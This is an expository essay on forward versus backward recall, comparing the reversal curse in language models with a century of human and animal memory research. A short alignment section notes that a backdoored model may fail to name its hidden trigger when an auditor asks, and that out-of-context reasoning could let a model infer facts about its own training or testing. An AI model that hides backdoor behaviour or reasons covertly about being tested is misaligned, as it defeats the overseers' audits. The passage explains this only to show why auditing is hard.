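# Forward and Backward Recall in People and Language Models, and What Reversal Failures Mean for AI Alignment

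## Forward and backward recall, and the dispute over language models

Forward recall means producing the second item of a learned pair or sequence when given the first, and backward recall means producing the first when given the second. Psychologists have compared the two in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have compared them in large language models since 2023. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother was, and it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it did not name Tom Cruise.

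Both questions depend on the same fact, and researchers disagree about what GPT-4 had learned. Some take cases like this as a sign that the model has no coherent picture of who is related to whom. Others see a fairly ordinary kind of one-way memory, since people too are slower to say the alphabet backwards. That comparison needs care, because Berglund and colleagues, who also mention the alphabet, say they know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one they report in models.

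The researchers call this the reversal curse; a plainer term is reversal failure. It occurs when a model trained on a fact in one order fails to produce it in the other. The Cruise case is only a suspected instance, because the researchers did not know exactly what text GPT-4 had learned from. They guess that in this text the parent comes before the celebrity less often than after.

Accounts of the curse usually say that a model trained on "A is B" fails on "B is A". This shorthand is slightly misleading, because failing to reverse a statement is only an error when the original supports the reversed version. "A robin is a bird" does not imply "a bird is a robin", so a model would be wrong to reverse it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition. The model is trained on a fact A *R* B, where *R* is a relation,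 and is then asked for A given B under the inverse relation *R*⁻¹. If *R* is "has as mother", *R*⁻¹ is "is the mother of".

### How a model comes to hold a fact

Developers build a language model mainly through next-token training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text before it. Suppose the training text contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". After "is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token, "Mary", becomes a little more probable after those words. It does the same for "Lee" after "Mary", and so on through the text. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that the model keeps no copies of the text, so the sentence leaves only a small change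 in the weights.

This sentence never trains the model to produce "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". His name comes first, so the model has to predict it from whatever preceded the sentence. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. The update is "myopic" in that it depends on the prediction of B from A, and not on any future need to predict A from B. It may therefore not put information about A into the representation of B, even though doing so would make sense.

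A model can also have access to a fact it did not learn in training, if the fact is in the text it is reading when it answers. Such information is said to be in context, while information learned in training is in weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, treat these as two ways of giving a model the same material. An experimenter can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new documents, or paste the documents into the prompt.

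Reversal failures occur when a model has to recall a fact from training without seeing it in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 infers "B is A" perfectly well when the prompt contains "A is B". So not knowing how "mother" and "son" are related is a poor explanation of the model's failure in the Cruise case. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also distinguishes a bias that comes from the order of the training text from a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another.

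### What a memory test can and cannot reveal

The vocabulary used here comes from experiments on people, in which the two classic procedures are recall and recognition (Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, 2026, *Specialized recall procedures*). In recall, the participant produces the item. Free recall allows any order, serial recall requires the original order, and cued recall supplies a hint, which may be the other half of a pair. In recognition, the participant sees the answer and picks it out or confirms it, as in a multiple-choice exam. Recognition usually yields higher scores, but not always. Tulving argued in *When is recall higher than recognition?* that the result depends on which test's cues give better access to what the person has stored.

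Psychologists mostly use paired associates to compare forward and backward recall. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* describes the method. People study randomly paired items, A–B, and the experimenter later shows A and asks for B (a forward test) or shows B and asks for A (a backward test). The associative symmetry hypothesis holds that people store the pair as a single unit, equally reachable from either item. The independent associations hypothesis holds that they store two links, A to B and B to A, which study can strengthen separately. Equal average scores in the two directions are consistent with both hypotheses, because two separate links might happen to be equally strong.

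A failure on any of these tests can mean either that the item is no longer in memory or that it is stored but the test did not elicit it. To distinguish these causes, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of words to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, with a category name before each word or group of words (for instance, "weapons" before "bomb, cannon"). For the recall test, half the students got a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got a sheet with the category names on it. Both halves had done the same thing until then, so they must have stored about the same amount. The students with the category names nevertheless recalled more words, and lucky guesses could explain only a small part of the difference. The students who started with the blank sheet must therefore have stored many words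 that they did not recall with it.

Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. A fact is available, or stored, if some cue brings it out, and accessible if the question at hand does. They concluded that nobody can infer what is in memory from what people recall under one set of conditions.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define the same distinction for language models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They ask a model each question *q* several times and score the question by the share of correct answers, *g*(*q*) = *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* counts the correct answers and *i* the incorrect ones. A model *encodes*, or stores, a fact if at least one prompt closely resembling the original source text scores above one half. It *knows* the fact only if every question in a fixed set scores above one half, and that set contains two wordings of the forward question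 and two of the backward one.

A cue can fail for reasons other than its direction. A model that has learned "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" but fail on the list entry "- Capital of X:", even though the country comes first in both. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that such a failure could mean either that the model learned the fact only weakly or that it never learned to retrieve facts through that form of request.

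### Three readings of a reversal failure

Most of the dispute over language models comes down to a choice between three accounts of what GPT-4 had stored about Cruise and Pfeiffer.

One reading is that the model had stored no relation between the two people, so it had no fact to reverse. On this missing-relation reading, training taught the model which words tend to follow which, and it produced "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" much as "little star" follows "twinkle, twinkle".

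On the one-way reading, the model has stored a real fact but can retrieve it only from Cruise's name. Similarly, a printed telephone directory lists a number for every name but is nearly useless for finding a name from a number. This reading applies the independent-associations hypothesis to a machine, with one of the two links missing. It also means that a model that answers in both directions may have stored two separate entries. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) contrasts such a pair of entries with a single concept that has no preferred direction.

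On the access reading, the model stored the fact in a form that could be used to answer either question, but the wording of the backward question fails to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

The one-way and access readings differ less than they seem to. By the definition just given, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in its original order, so a one-way link counts as an encoded fact. Someone who believes in one-way links can therefore accept that "the model encodes the fact but cannot recall it backwards". To favour the access reading, an experiment has to show that the model can reach the fact from B by some route.

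The plain backward question does little to separate the accounts, since all of them predict that it will fail. They differ on whether rewording it should help. If the relation is missing or the link runs one way, no rewording that mentions Pfeiffer and gives no hint of Cruise should help. If the problem is access, some rewording should work. This makes the access reading easy to confirm and hard to refute, because a defender can always hope that an untried cue will work better.

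**The probability of the right answer** is a more sensitive measure than the model's output, because a model that outputs the wrong name may still have raised the probability of the right one. Berglund and colleagues therefore compare *P*(*n* | *d*), the probability of the correct name *n* given a description *d*, with *P*(*n*ᵣ | *d*), the probability of a random name given the same description. They argue that even a program that predicts what people write, without aiming at truth, should show a difference, because writers vary their word order, which makes a text that contains "A is B" more likely to contain "B is A" too. The missing-relation and one-way readings both predict no advantage for the correct name. The access reading is compatible with either result, since the description might work partially as a cue and raise the name's probability a little, or fail completely and not raise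 it at all. An advantage would thus be strong evidence for the access reading, provided that nothing else in the description gives the name away. Finding no advantage would count against the access reading but not rule it out.

Recognition tests are less decisive in this dispute than they look. Suppose a model is asked whether Pfeiffer's son is Tom Hanks, Tom Cruise or Harrison Ford. If no relation is there, the model should do no better than chance, apart from any help it gets from names that often occur near each other. The access reading predicts success, because the right option is an extra cue. Calderon and colleagues reason that a model without a two-way association ought to struggle with backward questions in both recall and recognition. But a one-way link would be enough for recognition, because the option "Tom Cruise" is the forward cue. It leads to Pfeiffer, who matches the question.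 Tulving and Pearlstone raised a related concern about tests on people. They thought comparisons of recall with recognition were only partly relevant to their distinction, because a recognition test supplies the item that recall has to produce.

The result also depends heavily on how the experimenter scores the choice. Lampinen and colleagues never show the model the options. They compute the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and count the most probable one as its choice. A forward link therefore has no name to start from, and the exercise is a probability test in multiple-choice form.

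**Thinking**, the text that a model generates to work on a question before answering, should do little if the relation is missing, unless the model can derive the answer from other facts or guess it. Thinking could help more if the link is stored in only one direction. To find Pfeiffer's son, the model can list likely candidates and recall the mother of each until it reaches Pfeiffer. That should work for film stars and fail for people whom nobody would think to list. If the problem is access, thinking should help more widely, because each sentence the model writes is a further cue, but it should help mainly with facts that the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues distinguish three ways in which thinking could raise a score: by making the answers more varied, by allowing inference from other facts, and by making retrieval easier. Going through candidates is hard to place among these,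 because the model retrieves facts in the forward direction to infer one in the backward direction. A higher score alone will not show that the model did this.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have to infer much of what a model knows from its answers. Reversal failures make this harder because the answer depends on which end of the fact the question starts from. The same difficulty affects self-knowledge, a model's ability to report true facts about its own dispositions, training or knowledge. Suppose someone has trained a model with a backdoor trigger, an input feature such as a particular phrase that switches on an otherwise hidden behaviour. The training ran from phrase to behaviour, so an auditor who asks the model which phrase triggers the behaviour is asking for backward recall. If the model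 gives no answer, there may be no trigger, or the model may be unable to recall it in that direction. *The Reversal Curse* describes a phenomenon that members of its team came across during a project on situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and of its circumstances. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) classes that line of work as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning although none of the reasoning appears in the text before it. A model that is good at this could work out things about its own training or testing that no prompt mentioned, so a limit on which facts it can reverse also limits what it can work out unprompted.

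## Laboratory studies of word pairs in people

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists would have expected people to recall a learned pair better forward than backward, because they described learning as strengthening a bond from a stimulus to a response. Ebbinghaus, whose 1885 book founded the experimental study of memory, had already treated the forward and backward links as separate and thought that study strengthened the forward one more. Kahana recounts that the belief in a forward advantage went largely unchallenged until the 1950s and 1960s, when several experimenters found that people recalled pairs about equally well in both directions.

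### Practice at answering can look like a one-way link

Much of the older evidence came from the anticipation method. The experimenter shows the first item, A, the participant tries to say the second, B, and then both items appear together. After many rounds, the participant has practised saying B but has only read A. In a backward test, the participant has to say A without having practised it. This puts participants at a disadvantage with nonsense syllables, which were often used at the time, because they have to learn the syllables themselves as well as how they are paired.

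In 1962 Asch and Ebenholtz argued that the forward advantage came from this unequal practice, not from a one-way link. Repeatedly producing B increases its response availability, meaning how easily a person can produce it. (Tulving and Pearlstone used "available" differently, for any word still in memory.) Asch and Ebenholtz claimed that if two items are equally easy to produce, people recall either one from the other equally well. They called this the principle of associative symmetry.

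Their own evidence was limited. Kahana points out that the critical experiment yielded only 96 observations, from 12 people who each studied eight pairs of nonsense syllables. The pairs were also shown fairly slowly, with A alone for three seconds and then A and B together for three more. Participants therefore had time to rehearse a pair as A–B–A–B and could have learned the backward link that way.

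Murdock's experiments in the 1960s were better suited to the question. He showed people short lists of word pairs, without rounds of anticipation, and then gave them one member of each pair as a cue. Forward and backward recall were nearly identical at every list position, at every delay he tried, and whether people had seen the pair once, twice or three times. Mandler, Rabinowitz and Simon also found no difference in 1981. When people in their study could recall the words freely, they were far more likely to produce both members of a pair than only one.

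Ekstrand reviewed the decade of work up to 1966 and concluded that "if symmetry is not the rule, asymmetry will be very small". If anything, this conclusion overstates the asymmetry, because many of the studies used the anticipation method and paired items of different kinds, and either practice can produce asymmetry by itself.

Response availability is worth checking in language models too, since training can give a model more practice at producing one item than the other. But it does not explain the Cruise case well, because GPT-4 failed to produce "Tom Cruise", a famous name that it surely produces more readily than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

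### Attempts to equalise the two items

A double-function list can give both words in a pair the same practice, because each word is the cue in one pair and the answer in another. Someone who learns X–A, A–B and B–Y has practised both A and B as answers. Horowitz, Norman and Day used such lists in 1966 and then asked people for two free associations to each word. According to Kahana, recall was symmetric between A and B but not at the ends of a chain, where only one word of the pair had been both cue and answer. Asch and Ebenholtz would have predicted this pattern.

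*Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* reports the opposite result with the same type of list. Backward recall was significantly poorer than forward recall, which the paper presents as strong evidence against the symmetry principle. The difference in task may partly explain the conflicting results, because free association lets a person name any partner of a word, whereas a directed test requires the partner from the correct side.

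Levy and Nevill tried a different control in 1974. They used pairs of letters and digits, arguing that people know these so well that further practice could not make them easier to produce. They still found an asymmetry. Kahana doubts that the control worked, because other experiments had shown that producing an item helps memory more when the item is familiar.

### When one word is simply the better cue

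Asymmetry is easy to find when A and B are words of different kinds. In Lockhart's 1969 experiment, nouns were better cues for adjectives than adjectives were for nouns, and concrete nouns were better cues than abstract ones. But the order in which people had studied the two words had no effect. Bartling and Thompson replicated this in 1977 and found no asymmetry when both words were nouns or both were adjectives. These results concern which word works better as a cue, so they are not evidence that studying a pair creates a one-way link. Kahana suggests that a cue with many other associates brings rival answers to mind, which would make recall asymmetric even if the link itself were symmetric.

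Not every result fits this account. In *Backward recall of noun-adjective and adjective-noun paired-associate lists*, Chu, Merryman and Miller (1976) had people learn either noun–adjective or adjective–noun lists. People recalled the noun–adjective lists better in both directions. If the noun's advantage as a cue were the whole explanation, they should have recalled the adjective–noun lists better on the backward test, where the noun is the cue.

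A few experiments found a forward advantage even though the items were of the same kind and nobody had practised the answers by anticipation. In 1970 Wollen, Fox and Lowry showed people word pairs at one per second and had them read the pairs aloud, so they had little chance to rehearse silently. One group always took forward tests and another always took backward tests. Partway through learning, the forward group remembered more words.

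This might mean that symmetry depends on people silently rehearsing a pair in both orders when they have time. If so, the comparison with language models would be less fair than it looks, since next-token training involves no such rehearsal. However, Kahana concludes from the wider literature that presentation rate makes no difference with common words. He offers another explanation, that the first word affects how people interpret the second. Someone who reads "river–bank" may store "river" with the side of a river, but later think of money when given only "bank" as a cue. The forward cue, "river", doesn't have this problem. The asymmetries in this literature are typically under ten per cent.

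### Testing each pair twice

Wolford pointed out in 1971 that equal average recall in the two directions is consistent with two separate links between the words as well as with a single one. Suppose someone studies 40 pairs and gets 20 right, or 50 per cent, on a forward test and 20 right on a backward test. If each pair is one unit, the same 20 pairs should be right on both tests, apart from lapses of attention. If the two links are independent, only about 10 pairs should be right on both.

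To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to test every pair twice and count how often the two outcomes agree. The invented results below have the same averages.

| | Backward test right | Backward test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward test right** | *a* = 16 | *b* = 4 |
| **Forward test wrong** | *c* = 4 | *d* = 16 |

A standard measure of agreement in such a table is Yule's *Q*:

*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

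Here *Q* is (256 − 16) / (256 + 16), or about .88. *Q* ranges from −1 to +1, and is 0 when the outcomes are independent. It would be 0 here if every cell had 10 pairs, and 1 if the two mixed cells had none. As the table shows, *Q* can be .88 even when one pair in five changes its outcome between tests.

Kahana ran this kind of experiment with 15 students at Brandeis University. They studied lists of 12 noun pairs on a computer, which displayed each pair for two seconds while the student read it aloud from left to right. Four pairs appeared once, four three times and four five times. Before the test, the student judged whether grids on the screen matched and had to get 30 judgments in a row right, so that no one was tested on a pair immediately after seeing it.

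On the first test, half the pairs had a forward cue and half a backward cue. After another round of grid matching, students took a second test on all 12 pairs, with half cued in the same direction as before and half in the opposite direction. Each student completed six lists in an hour, with new words in each, for a total of 72 pairs, 36 cued in the same direction on both tests and 36 cued once in each direction.

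On the first test, average recall was .569 forward and .565 backward. More study helped both directions about equally. Forward recall was .329 for pairs that had appeared once and .732 for pairs that had appeared five times, and backward recall was .336 and .718.

Kahana then calculated *Q* for each student. The mean was .88 when both tests ran in the same direction and .91 when they ran in opposite directions. The same-direction figure is the control, because a student whose attention wanders may answer differently even on two identical tests. If the forward and backward links were independent, *Q* should have been much lower when the direction changed, but it was no lower at all. Such high values are also unusual in tests of this type. When people learn A–B and then A–C, their recall of B is almost uncorrelated with their recall of C, and the correlation between recognising an item and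 recalling it is typically around .55.

Kahana concludes that the forward and backward links between paired items are either a single symmetric association or two associations with highly correlated strengths. He limits this conclusion to people who study pairs of meaningful items and know they may be tested in either direction. Caplan, Glaholt and McIntosh found in *Linking Associative and Serial List Memory* that forward and backward recall agree less when people study groups of three words.

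### Whether the symmetry is partly an artefact

Two separate links can produce a high *Q* if some pairs are learned better than others. For example, a student might pay attention to 20 of 40 pairs and neglect the rest. Each attended pair has a 90 per cent chance of success in each direction, and each neglected pair has a 10 per cent chance. Within each group, success in one direction is independent of success in the other. On average, 16.4 pairs will succeed both ways, 16.4 will fail both ways, and 3.6 will fall in each of the mixed cells. These counts nearly match the table above and give a *Q* of .91.

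Differences between people have the same effect when an experimenter pools their results, because someone with a good memory tends to succeed on both tests. Aenugu and Huber (2021), in *Asymmetric Weights and Retrieval Practice in an Autoassociative Neural Network Model*, warn that both kinds of difference can artificially produce symmetry.

Kahana had anticipated much of this. He calculated *Q* separately for each student, which removes the differences between people. The varying number of presentations does not explain the high *Q* values either, since *Q* was .94 and .96 for pairs that had appeared only once. The same-direction control is also evidence against the imaginary case, in which two forward tests would use the same link and so should agree better than a forward and a backward test. Kahana's students showed no such gap in mean *Q*.

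However, that control is less sensitive than it looks. *Q* is a rescaled odds ratio, with *ad*/*bc* equal to (1 + *Q*)/(1 − *Q*), so large differences in the odds ratio become small differences in *Q* when *Q* is close to 1. When Kahana pooled the students' tables, *Q* was .99 for same-direction tests and .97 for opposite-direction tests, which correspond to odds ratios of about 199 and 66. He notes that pooling inflates *Q*, and rounding makes these ratios rough, but there may still be a real difference between the two conditions.

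Recalling a word is a form of practice, so the first test changes what the second one measures. Kahana's students scored better on the second test when it went in the same direction as the first. Aenugu and Huber focused their reanalysis of his data on this effect.

Aenugu and Huber started from a small neural network that Rizzuto and Kahana had fitted to each student's results in 2001. Its parameter ρ is the correlation between how well study builds the link from the left word to the right word and how well it builds the reverse link. Rizzuto and Kahana had found values close to 1 for every student. Aenugu and Huber changed some details of the network and still got an average of .94 when it did not learn from the tests. When they let it learn from each successful recall, the average fell to .45 with one way of learning and .44 with another.

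The versions with practice also matched the data better. The average misfit dropped from 9.1 to 4.6 in one and 4.9 in the other, although some improvement was likely because each had one more adjustable parameter.

ρ drops because counting a first success as practice lets the network match the students' results with less variation in strength between pairs. A student who got a pair right on the first test nearly always got it right again in the same direction. A network that cannot learn from tests can reproduce this only if some pairs are much stronger than others. When pairs vary that much, ρ must also be high, or the network's backward results will scatter too widely around its forward ones.

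An average of .45 describes few of the students well, because individual values ranged from 0 to 1. Students who showed no sign of learning from the tests had values near 1, and those who had learned a lot from them had low values, in some cases zero. Aenugu and Huber say it is unclear whether practice created the asymmetry or enlarged an existing one. With 15 students and about 36 pairs per student in each condition, the estimates are also fairly rough.

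Their other finding, which does not depend on a network, is that among pairs a student recalled correctly on both tests, answers came faster on the second test, and the gain in speed was larger when the direction had not changed. This would be hard to explain if nothing in the students' memory were directional. But even if Aenugu and Huber are right, the result is still far from a reversal failure, because students who read a pair from left to right could, on average, recall it equally well from either side.

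### Practice in one direction, and pairs that belong together

Waugh had found a similar effect of practice on speed in 1970. Her participants learned a double-function list to a set standard and then went through it 15 more times in the forward direction. Their answers became faster over the first five or six rounds. When she switched to 15 rounds of backward tests, they slowed nearly to their initial speed. Waugh proposed that the association in memory might still be symmetric, and that the extra training had made only the act of answering directional.

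By 2019, after several replications of Kahana's result, researchers tentatively agreed on symmetry, at least for words unrelated in meaning. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked whether symmetry also held for related words in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*.

In their first experiment, people studied 30 unrelated pairs, such as "baker–mountain", mixed with 30 related ones, such as "teacher–classroom". They were then tested repeatedly on all 60 pairs and saw the correct answer after each attempt. On the first test, they saw the first word of each pair and had to recall the second. On the next test, they saw the second word and had to recall the first. The direction kept alternating, and the analysis covered up to eight tests. If people store a pair as one two-way link, each test should improve recall on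 the next. If they store it as two separate one-way links, a test should help only later tests in the same direction, so scores should rise only on every other test.

Performance on unrelated pairs improved on every test, as expected if a single link joins the two words, while related pairs produced the staircase. On even-numbered tests, which reversed the direction, accuracy on unrelated pairs was 10 percentage points higher than on odd-numbered tests, and answers came 70 milliseconds sooner. Neither accuracy nor speed improved significantly for related pairs.

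The staircase was harder to interpret because many words belonged to two pairs, so "classroom" could bring to mind either "teacher" or "student". Rehani and Caplan had shown in 2011 that lists of this type make successive tests agree less even when the direction stays the same, probably because the partners compete. Popov and colleagues therefore put each word in only one pair in the second experiment. They also drew the related pairs from 30 kinds of relation, rather than only people and places as in the first experiment, and preregistered their main analysis. Thirty participants took six tests each.

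The result held, though the staircase was less pronounced. People soon got nearly all the related pairs right, leaving little room for improvement, so the early tests are the most informative. Between the first and second tests, accuracy rose by 24 points for unrelated pairs and by a non-significant 3 points for related pairs. Accuracy for related pairs then rose by 9 points on the third test, when the original direction returned, so there had still been room to improve. Between the first two tests, 93 per cent of the related pairs improved less than the average unrelated pair, so a few odd pairs were not responsible for the difference.

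Popov and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may fuse related words into a compound that depends on their order, since a "forest hunter" is a person and a "hunter forest" is a place. Alternatively, people may store the relation along with the words, and "X works in Y" is a different relation from "X is a workplace for Y". This is the distinction between *R* and *R*⁻¹ in the definition of a reversal failure.

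Caplan, Boulton and Gagné had already found a hint of the same thing in 2014, when they studied compound words. Forward and backward recall agreed less for pairs such as "rose–bud" than for pairs of unrelated words. That result was harder to interpret, because "rosebud" is an existing word and "budrose" is not, so participants may not have needed to form a new association.

These results bear more directly on factual knowledge than a century of studies using random word pairs does. As Popov and colleagues point out, much learning outside the laboratory links things that are meaningfully related. The kind of facts that language models fail to reverse connect their terms by a relation with a direction, such as motherhood or authorship. If people store such facts the way they store "teacher–classroom", practising recall in one direction may do little to improve recall in the other. For example,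 students who practise naming each country's capital might get no faster at naming the country when given the capital.

The same experiments also show a limit to the resemblance. The first test ran forward and the second backward, and people did equally well on related pairs in both. Because the forward test had not measurably strengthened the backward link, Popov and colleagues infer that people formed both links when they first studied the pair. Some of the backward success may come from prior knowledge, since anyone who sees "classroom" can guess "teacher". Prior knowledge would not help with a new fact about strangers, such as the name of somebody's mother. Neither experiment tested facts of this kind, which have a directional relation like the related pairs but are as arbitrary as the unrelated ones.

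## Where direction matters in human and animal learning

People who recall word pairs equally well in both directions still cannot quickly recite the alphabet backwards. Psychologists were already arguing about a similar mismatch when Ebbinghaus began his experiments. Some pointed out that a person who has learned the Greek alphabet cannot easily recite it in reverse. Others assumed that backward links existed, because they needed them to explain deliberate movement. In their account, a child moves by accident and enjoys the result, and later the thought of that pleasure brings back the movement that came before it.

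### Relearning a list in reverse

*Memory* describes how Ebbinghaus tested the question on himself alone. He learned six lists of 16 nonsense syllables until he could repeat each list without a mistake. A day later he learned the same syllables in a different order and measured how much less time he needed than the first time. This measure, called savings, can detect a link that is too weak to bring a syllable to mind, much as the probability a language model assigns to the right answer can detect a link that is too weak for the model to produce that answer.

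Ebbinghaus saved about a third of the original time when he relearned lists in the same order. In ten experiments with the order reversed, his average time fell from 1,249 seconds to 1,094, a saving of 12.4 per cent. *Memory* also describes his results for other orders, which can be compared with these savings.

| Order on the second day | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 33% |
| Reversed | 12.4% |
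| Forward, skipping one syllable each time | 10.8% |
| Forward, skipping two | 7.0% |
| Reversed, skipping one | 5% |
| Scrambled, except for the first and last syllables | 0.5% |

The scrambled lists controlled for familiarity with the syllables. He saved almost no time learning them, so the saving on the reversed lists must have come from links between neighbouring syllables. A syllable's link to the one before it was a little over a third as strong as its link to the one after it, and about as strong as its link to the syllable two places ahead.

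These figures all come from Ebbinghaus testing himself, and he knew what he was looking for. This worried him, so he repeated the skipping experiments with shuffled sheets, so that he did not know how he had rearranged each list. The saving from skipping one syllable fell from 152 seconds to 110. He reports no such check for the reversed lists, where the saving varied from 8 seconds in one experiment to 236 in another.

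Ebbinghaus used the result to reconcile the two camps. In a series of only two items, the second is linked only to the first, so with enough repetition it will bring the first to mind. In a long series, a middle item has links in both directions, and the forward one is stronger. However often a person repeats the series, the next item will come to mind instead of the previous one, so the series will never run backwards by itself. On this account, a person who cannot recite the Greek alphabet backwards still has some knowledge of the reverse order, and Ebbinghaus expected them to learn it faster than they had originally learned the alphabet.

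He expected a poem or a speech to be different. Meaningful text is quick to learn largely because each part leads on to the next, and reversing the words destroys that connection. So a person might take as long to learn a poem backwards as it took to learn it forwards. He gives no measurements for poems or the alphabet, so both predictions are only his opinion.

### Which neighbour comes to mind next

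If Ebbinghaus was right about competition, the forward bias should be easiest to see when people can recall items in either direction. They can in free recall, where someone who has just recalled the eighth word on a list may continue with the seventh, the ninth or any other.

For a long time psychologists thought that order hardly mattered in free recall. Asch and Ebenholtz (1962) found no significant difference between the number of forward and backward steps, but they counted steps of every size together. Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, separated the steps by lag, which is the list position of the next word recalled minus the position of the word just recalled. Going from the eighth word to the ninth is a lag of +1, and going from the eighth to the seventh is a lag of −1. He analyzed six data sets that Murdock and his collaborators had collected, in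 which people heard or saw lists of 20 to 40 words once.

All six sets showed much the same pattern. After recalling a word, people were about twice as likely to recall next the word that had followed it as the word that had preceded it. They also made the forward step faster. This forward bias lasted throughout recall. Late in recall, however, people made long jumps forward and backward about equally often, which may be why the bias did not show up in the earlier count.

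In his later review, Kahana calls the effect extremely robust. It appears with short and long lists, fast and slow presentation rates, common and rare words, and younger and older adults. It even appears when people do a demanding task between words, which leaves little chance to rehearse the list silently. The bias therefore probably does not come only from rehearsing the words in order.

A two-to-one preference describes which neighbour people recall when both are candidates, not how much worse they are at recalling backwards. A modest difference in link strength can often determine which one they recall. To get some idea of how large the difference might be, Kahana fitted a standard model of memory search to one of the data sets. With links of equal strength in both directions, the model produced no forward bias. When he let the two strengths differ and also changed how the model rehearses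 words, it fitted far better, with study strengthening the forward link about one and a half times as much as the backward one. Because he made several changes together, the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the unequal links.

### From pairs to triples and longer lists

Memory for lists can be compared more directly with memory for word pairs by asking the same kind of question, in which the experimenter shows one word from a list and asks for the word just after or just before it. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, tested groups of three words and longer lists, and found that people were better at recalling the following word in both. They concluded that people may use a different associative process to remember pairs than to remember sequences of three or more words.

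A later experiment casts doubt on such a sharp break. Caplan and colleagues gave 42 people lists of 18 nouns, grouped into nine pairs or six triples, and showed each noun once for just under two seconds. People recalled the triples less well than the pairs, but they recalled about as accurately and quickly backward as forward. The main difference from Kahana and Caplan's study may be repetition. Kahana and Caplan's participants had seen the material several times, and had learned the longest lists, of 19 nouns, until they could recite them perfectly. Someone who goes through a list repeatedly produces each word after the one before it, if only silently, and so gets practice in one direction. *An Account of Associative Learning in Memory Recall* presents a model designed to reproduce Klein, Addis and Kahana's related finding that the forward bias in recall grows as people study the same list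 repeatedly.

Caplan and colleagues prefer to explain pairs and lists with a single process. Under their isolation principle, the two differ only in how well a pair of neighbours is shielded from everything else the person studied. A pair studied in isolation has no other neighbours to compete with it, but a pair within a list does. In the list A–B–C–D–E, someone who sees C and has to recall D may think of B instead, while someone who sees D and has to recall C may think of E. Because the competitors differ, recall can succeed in one direction and fail in the other even when the link between C and D is the same in both cases.

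The mistakes in their experiment fit this idea. Participants gave 1,739 wrong words, and 411 of these were the third word of the triple they were asked about. No other word on the list was given in error nearly as often. Ebbinghaus had given much the same reason why people can recall a two-item series backwards but not a long one, but he also thought the backward link was weaker.

### Answering backward by searching forward

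People can recall short lists in reverse, and their timing gives a clue to how they do it. In *Forward and Backward Recall*, participants memorised lists of four to six words, and only then learned whether to type them forward or backward. In forward recall, the first word was slow and the rest came at an even pace. Backward recall was slower overall, slowing further after the start and then speeding up steadily towards the end.

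The proposed explanation is that people recall a list backward by silently running through it forward, repeatedly. To produce the fourth of five words, they run through the first four, to produce the third, they run through the first three, and so on. Each run is shorter than the last, which would explain why they speed up. Response times are only indirect evidence about silent steps, but the speedup would be hard to explain if people followed a chain of backward links that each took about the same time.

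A person asked which letter comes before M can start at J, say "J, K, L, M" and read off the answer. The correct backward answer comes entirely from forward links, as it does when a language model goes through film stars to find Pfeiffer's son. This method requires a good place to start, which the alphabet always has.

So the alphabet is a poor parallel for a plain reversal failure. It is a long sequence that people have recited forward many times and almost never backward, and each letter has a strong forward neighbour that interferes with backward recall. People can also work around the problem. Answering the question about Pfeiffer's son takes one step across one relation, so it seems more like recalling a word pair. But it also resembles recalling a list, because the words that follow "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in the training text are the name's forward neighbours, and next-token training makes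 the model better at producing those.

### Sidman's test of symmetry

Learning a name is closer to learning an ordinary fact than learning a list is, and it has to work in both directions, because a listener goes from the word to the thing and a speaker goes from the thing to the word. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species* gives the example of "door". Hearing the word brings a door to mind, and seeing a door brings the word to mind.

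Murray Sidman and his colleagues turned this into a test that works without language. In training, the participant sees a sample picture and is rewarded for choosing B1 when the sample is A1 and B2 when it is A2. Once the participant has learned both pairs, the experimenter swaps the roles, showing B1 as the sample with A1 and A2 as the options. These test trials earn no reward and are scattered among forward trials, so that the participant cannot learn the backward pairing during the test. Guessing would be right half the time.

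This is a recognition test, so a participant can pass it with only a forward link from A1 to B1. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of symmetry than recalling a word pair backward. A failure is more striking than a failure of backward recall, because the participant failed to use even the forward link.

Sidman's group tested monkeys and baboons for symmetry in 1982 and found none. Later results have mostly been similar. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) cites two reviews by Lionello-DeNolf that cover 40 animal studies. She judged that 16 offered no evidence of symmetry and that only seven were clearly positive with no obvious alternative explanation. Of those seven, five involved pigeons, two involved sea lions and none involved primates, so closeness to humans does not predict success.

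The animals in all seven successful studies had received extra training. Many had practised matching a picture to itself, for example, and some had learned a few of the backward pairs directly. A chimpanzee called Ai learned Arabic numerals and signs for colours and objects, but at least at first her trainers had to teach her each one in both directions.

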